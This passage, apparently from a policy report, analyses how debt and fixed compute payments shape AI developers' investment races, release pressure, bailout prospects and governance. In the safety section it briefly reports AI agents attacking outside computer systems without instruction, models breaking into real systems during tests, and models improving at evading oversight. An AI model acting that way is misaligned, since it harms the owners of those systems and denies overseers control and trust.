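The players are firms competing for a few dominant positions. Each chooses how much to invest, and investing more improves its chance of winning. Its payoff is its expected revenue minus what it spends. Some of that revenue would otherwise have gone to a rival, so winning it benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. As a result, firms invest more than would be best for them collectively.

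A simple example with made-up numbers shows the problem. Two firms can each spend 10 or 25 on computing. If they spend the same amount, each has an even chance of winning the whole market. If one spends more, it wins with a probability of 80 percent. The market is worth 100 if both spend 10, 105 if only one spends 25, and 110 if both do. A firm's expected profit is:

| | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends 25 |
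|---|---|---|
| Firm spends 10 | 40 | 11 |
| Firm spends 25 | 59 | 30 |

Each firm earns more by spending 25, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend 25 and earn 30 each. They would have earned 40 each if both had spent 10, because the extra 30 they spent together made the market worth only 10 more.

The larger buildout is also more fragile. If the market turned out to be worth 60 percent less, firms that had each spent 10 would still expect to make 10, but firms that had each spent 25 would expect to lose 3.

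In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, which adds timing and debt, firms commit early to get a head start, before they know what AI will earn. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialized machines when few others want them, which deepens their losses. Because firms also own shares in one another and rely on one another's contracts, one firm's failure can spread to others.

Rungcharoenkitkul uses company accounts and disclosed deals to estimate that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract few extra sales. New capacity then adds little to the industry's revenue, but a firm can still use it to take customers from rivals. If these ratios held exactly and applied to all of the $800 billion that hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $530 billion at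 a ratio of 1.5 and about $270 billion at a ratio of three.

These results assume that a few firms will win most of the market, that the machines are hard to reuse, and that the firms cannot agree to hold back. The evidence on reuse is mixed, since old chips still rent well in a shortage. The assumption that a few firms will win most of the market is more doubtful. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares AI with internet search, where Google had far more data than Microsoft to learn from, and finds a much smaller gap in scale between frontier developers and open-weight models. If customers can switch easily, firms may be unable to win a lasting position.

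Firms may race if they believe that a small lead is worth a lot. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) describes a market in which the returns to a model's skill rise steeply at the top, so each firm overinvests to stay ahead. Overinvesting can be rational for each firm. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, likewise calls heavy investment the dominant choice for any large firm and "not necessarily irrational".

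The estimate of 1.5 is most open to challenge on the value of AI. If AI raises economic output enough, even today's spending could be too low. The scenarios in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional economic growth in total by 2030. An efficient industry would build far more computing capacity if growth were near the top of that range than if it were near the bottom.

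A race and a justified boom are hard to distinguish from investment data, because firms would spend heavily if they expected enormous gains, but also if they expected modest gains and feared falling behind competitors. Revenue per unit of computing over the next few years would be better evidence.

Customers may also benefit from a computing surplus that hurts investors, because it lowers prices. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that a bubble in a new technology can bring real benefits if shareholders finance it, but is more dangerous if bank credit does. By that standard, the shift toward debt in 2026 is worrying, while Anthropic's share sale is a safer way to raise money.

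If firms invest too much because each fears the others, higher interest rates push their investment closer to the amount that would be best for them jointly. But in autumn 2026 the increase was largest for neoclouds and small site developers, and smallest for the hyperscalers, which do most of the spending. Tighter credit may therefore reduce the number of competitors without slowing the race much.

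### Chinese developers

China's largest technology companies finance AI much as American hyperscalers did before 2026, mainly with profits from their other businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Meta alone has since committed many times that amount to leases and purchases, but Alibaba could afford its plan without a guarantor. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek.

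Independent developers have much less money. Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about $1.2 billion when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, around 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in November. At the prices used earlier, $1.2 billion buys the computing equipment for a site of about 43 MW.

For the richer Chinese companies, chips have been a tighter limit than money. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2025 Tencent said it would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Tencent was highly profitable, so a shortage of money was probably not the reason.

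Chinese companies have also rented computing abroad. In 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to press reports. Renting saves a developer the cost of buying chips, but Chinese companies can do this only as long as American rules allow it.

Chip restrictions also make it harder for Chinese AI companies to borrow. Nvidia cannot easily guarantee the financing of a Chinese data center that would use chips it is not allowed to sell there, and lenders have less reason to finance a building if its tenant may not be able to fill it with chips. Even with access to more chips, Z.ai and MiniMax would need more money to buy them, whereas Alibaba and Tencent could probably pay for a much larger number of advanced chips than they have been able to buy.

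## What the financing means for AI safety and governance

The borrowing could affect AI safety in four ways. Developers might rush out models to pay their bills, governments might have to rescue them, a crash might weaken safety work, and lenders and investors might gain some power over what developers do. Much of the case for each rests on prediction, because the largest payments fall due after 2027.

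### Fixed payments and the pressure to release

A developer with large fixed payments needs revenue from new models to cover them, so holding a model back over a safety concern becomes expensive. Pausing work would also save Anthropic very little, because it owes its minimum payments either way.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and warns that this could hurt its competitive position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company also admits capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic could not safely skip a payment to gain time, because a default on some obligations could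 trigger defaults on others and cause it to lose access to computing.

It is much harder to show that any developer has released a model early to meet its financial obligations. Anthropic has loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Many readers took earlier versions as a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, even if competitors did not pause. The third version relies more on published risk reports and the company's own judgment. But competition could explain that change, because even a developer with no debt loses customers when its models fall behind.

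Anthropic has also given up sales on principle, by refusing to let the U.S. military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would act if a safety problem delayed a release.

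Public shareholders cannot easily use their votes to speed up Anthropic's releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But investors can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

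### What a six-month delay would cost Anthropic

If a model is late, Anthropic loses the revenue it would have brought in during the delay, but the delay doesn't increase what the company owes its suppliers. Anthropic's fixed payments determine how long it can manage without that revenue.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $35 billion per half-year. Other costs, at the level assumed earlier, add $12.5 billion. The table applies these costs to January–June 2027. Planned revenue grows 15 percent a quarter, the pace needed to reach Anthropic's 2028 projection.

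| What happens to revenue | Revenue | Lost compared with plan | Cash gained or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as planned | $48 billion | 0 | About 0 |
| Stays flat because a new model is late | $39 billion | $9 billion | −$9 billion |
| Falls 20 percent as customers leave for a rival | $31 billion | $17 billion | −$17 billion |
| Stops completely | 0 | $48 billion | −$48 billion |

A delay that only holds revenue flat would cost Anthropic $9 billion, about 4 percent of the $249 billion it had in cash and investments after its share sale. That would be the full cost if the late model let Anthropic catch up at once. If revenue instead grew at the planned rate from the lower starting point, it would stay about a quarter below plan, which would cost another $36 billion over the following year.

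Waiting also becomes more expensive over time. The same six months of flat revenue would cost about $16 billion in early 2028, when payments to suppliers would also be much higher.

These figures suggest that Anthropic can afford a delay if it judges one necessary. OpenAI could less easily afford one, because it expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027 even without a delay. If it delayed, it would have to ask investors for more money just as its growth slowed. If fixed payments are pushing any large developer to release models sooner, it is more likely to be OpenAI than Anthropic, but OpenAI's contracts are not public and there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

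### What could soften the cost

Anthropic's computing capacity arrives in stages, and the company mostly pays for each stage as it arrives. A delay in early 2027 would therefore come before the largest bills. But Anthropic cannot refuse capacity from Google or Amazon just because its own plans are delayed.

The SpaceX contracts are more flexible. If Anthropic gave 90 days' notice at the start of a six-month delay, it would save up to $9.3 billion in the last three months, about as much as it would lose from flat revenue. But it might not get the machines back during a shortage.

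A developer could also rent out machines it was not using, as SpaceX does, if its contracts allow it. While computing is scarce, a developer that slowed down alone could probably recover much of its cost this way. But its most likely customers are its rivals, who could use the machines to train their own models, in which case the pause would do little to slow the field.

If every developer slowed training at once, the freed-up computers would be harder to rent out, but they would not speed up a rival's training. Most of Anthropic's computing goes into research and training, so an industry-wide slowdown could free a lot of capacity. Rents would fall unless developers used that capacity to run existing models for more customers.

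Guarantees help the lenders much more than the developer. Brinsa argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such support starts to look like ownership when AI revenue arrives late. Guarantees matter for safety because, if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom or Google could take over the racks or buildings and keep the computing running.

### What developers say about slowing down

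In June 2026, Anthropic called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company filed confidentially to sell shares in the same week. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

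By September the request had become more urgent. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being instructed to. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

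The commitments are much narrower than the statements. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and has since begun working with them. Amodei wants limits on the pace of progress to apply across the industry, and Mowshowitz concludes from the share-sale filing that Anthropic will not adopt them alone. In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue for its mission many times.

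Developers say competition stops them from acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed but that no company can risk going first. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that American antitrust law could prevent an agreement among rivals, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

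A joint slowdown would protect each developer's market share, but developers would still have to cover their costs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic could probably afford a delay of that length even if its revenue stopped growing, because at the third quarter's pace its money would last until 2030. OpenAI's plan depends on revenue rising almost tenfold between 2026 and 2030, so a two-year slowdown could force it to renegotiate its contracts or raise far more money. Developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer rules that let them keep selling existing models during a slowdown.

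### Whether governments would rescue a developer

If a developer owes enough money and its models are important enough, a government may decide that it cannot let the company fail. Lenders who expect this would charge too little for risky loans, and the developer would take larger risks. The government might also become a worse regulator, since it would lose money whenever it delayed a model from a company whose debt it had guaranteed.

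In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could make it easier and cheaper to finance AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said that the United States had at least five frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

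Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. But in a letter that October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment.

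Talk of a rescue returned in 2026. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in September that frontier developers' only way to deal with their potential liability was to "go to the government and say, nationalise us, please". Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, agrees and extends the argument to the loans behind data centers, predicting that the federal government will end up bearing their risk.

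The comparison is with Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that Congress created but private shareholders owned. The government had no legal duty to cover Fannie Mae's debts, but in September 2008 it took over the company and its sister company, Freddie Mac, and eventually put about $190 billion into them. A promise made in calm times, like Sacks's, is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis.

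Governments have provided more limited support. In November 2025 the U.S. Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, and federal agencies have offered land for data centers. The government also bought about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. These measures make computing cheaper or more plentiful, but none commits the government to paying a developer's rent.

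The U.S. government has not always treated a frontier developer as too important to harm. It told its agencies to drop Anthropic and declared the company a national security risk to its suppliers. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan also lists nationalization among Anthropic's political risks.

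Bond prices suggest that investors do not expect the government to rescue every company in the buildout. They would not demand 16 percent a year from CoreWeave if they expected the government to repay the company's debt. OpenAI has no public bonds, so its lenders' expectations are harder to see.

Sacks's argument is persuasive if one developer fails in a strong market, because rivals would want its staff, models and machines. It is weaker if demand falls for all developers at once. Even then, a government could keep important systems running without repaying every lender, by lending to a bankrupt developer while courts reduced its debts. It could attach safety conditions to the loan. Whether a rescue helped or harmed oversight would depend on its terms.

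### How a crash could affect safety

A crash would leave behind many working chips. At the rent used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $90 million, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. If rents fell by three-quarters, the same run would cost about $23 million, which many more companies and governments could afford, including some with little interest in safety. They would still need skilled staff and data, and older chips use more electricity for the same work.

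Developers short of money might also cut safety work before the products that bring in revenue. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, although it kept its other responsible-AI staff. In one week of July 2026, safety work used only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development computing. Cutting that work would save little money, so a developer's choice to cut or protect it would be good evidence of its priorities.

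Mergers between AI developers could improve safety or weaken it. Governments would have fewer companies to inspect, and the remaining companies would find it easier to agree on limits. But a buyer might not keep a failed company's safety commitments. For instance, a company that bought Anthropic's models out of bankruptcy would have no obvious duty to preserve the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Creditors would want to sell the models to the highest bidder, even if another bidder would be more careful with them.

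Optimists predict that a crash would slow the race. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts global AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. Two months of data may not show a trend, and Broadcom's partners announced a $63 billion deal for Anthropic in October. Parekh expects builders to finish the data centers anyway, but more slowly.

Less borrowing would mean fewer new machines, but the existing ones would keep working, so developers could go on training models of today's size for years. A crash would have more effect on plans for much larger models. American developers that rely on credit would also suffer more from a crash than profitable Chinese companies like Alibaba and Tencent. If the Americans' lead narrowed, they might feel more pressure to hurry.

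All of these effects are predictions. Layoffs and sales of models could come within months of a crash, while a shortage of new data centers would take years to slow training. The early period after a crash is therefore more worrying than the later one.

### Whether lenders could oversee developers

Developers need outside money, so the people who supply it can set conditions. Lenders and guarantors already set detailed ones, including some on the choice of chips. A lender could also require a developer to admit outside evaluators or report serious incidents.

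Banks have done something comparable for other large projects under the Equator Principles, which a group of banks adopted in 2003. Members check the environmental and social risks of the projects they finance and write conditions into the loans. The known terms of the AI deals contain no such conditions on model safety, so applying them to AI remains a proposal.

Lenders had more bargaining power by autumn 2026, and they mostly used it to ask for higher rates and better protection. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing "fear and exasperation" among them. The best time to add other conditions is before a loan closes. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, similarly argues that governance should begin with finance and infrastructure before they lock in a path, though the paper is conceptual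 and doesn't test this claim against data.

Lenders' interests only partly match the public's. Lenders care about an accident that would stop rent payments, but not about harm that falls entirely on others. They may also want a developer to release a profitable model soon. A badly written loan condition could even give managers a strong reason to hide an incident, for example by letting lenders demand immediate repayment if it is reported.

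Amodei's embedded evaluators avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on the developer's revenue for repayment. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

### What investors and insurers have learned

Selling shares has already forced Anthropic to disclose a great deal. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic told investors that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and that its models were getting better at evading oversight. In a November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, Rijo reported.

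American investors can sue over false or misleading statements in such a filing, which gives a company reason to be accurate but can also encourage vague wording. The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe mainly as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability, because securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome. The filing discussed those business risks but also named the danger to humanity. Mowshowitz still thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

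Anthropic openly said that its product could be catastrophic, and still sold its shares for more than it had first proposed. The disclosure gave the public and regulators useful information, but it did not make it harder for the company to raise money.

Insurers could be stricter, because they lose money if the harm occurs. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An insurer that refuses cover, or offers it only after a safety inspection, gives companies a financial reason to be careful.

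Insurance for the worst accidents may not exist in the first place. Anthropic warns in its filing that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may not have enough capacity to pay. EconoTimes adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Congress responded in 1957 by capping operators' liability and promising public money for a severe accident, and the industry kept building.

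The way developers finance computing could also leave less money for victims of a catastrophe. Suppose a court ordered Anthropic to pay them $400 billion. They could claim its cash and investments, then about $249 billion, along with its models and other property. They could not claim the leased chips or the buildings, because other companies own them and lenders have first claim on them. Broadcom's and Google's guarantees would not cover the victims either.

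### Large sites as something to inspect

Data centers are much easier to find than software. A gigawatt site needs permits, a grid connection and years of construction, and it is visible by satellite. Loan documents and company filings often include the tenant, capacity and chip type. Epoch AI already combines satellite images with permits to track some of the largest sites.

A regulator could use this to find where a developer might train a very large model, or to notice an unreported site. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations on one-twentieth of a 1 GW campus would take about 55 days and could look the same from outside as serving customers. Inspectors would need access to records or machines to tell the difference.

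### When regulation becomes a credit risk

A law can stop a developer from earning revenue without ending its payments for computing. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, and it can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

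A developer's loss of a market could matter more to lenders than a fine. At the third quarter's pace of revenue, a fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion. Assuming a fifth of its sales come from the EU, losing them for the first half of 2027 would leave its revenue nearly $10 billion below plan. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers about $35 billion over those six months. It could pay from its cash, but a developer with little cash might default.

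A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026 seeks a much broader restriction. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. According to EconoTimes, they asked the court to bar the development or deployment of more capable AI systems, and to stop AI from carrying out or directing research into such systems on its own.

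A court seems unlikely to grant such a broad order, and the case has not stopped anyone's work. If one were granted, developers could probably keep selling existing models, so their revenue might flatten rather than disappear. The order would still be unusually dangerous for lenders because it would affect many tenants at once. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, warns that different deals can depend on the same customer. This order could also affect a guarantor, since Google is a defendant and supports the rent on several of Anthropic's buildings.

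Lenders who take this risk seriously could charge careless developers more or refuse to lend to them, which would reward good safety practice. They could also lobby against strict rules to protect loans they have already made. Lobbying becomes more tempting as the debt grows, and regulators may hesitate to restrict a model if they think doing so would bankrupt the companies that built its data centers. Regulators could reduce that problem by announcing limits before developers sign contracts, so that lenders can account for them when forecasting what a site will earn.
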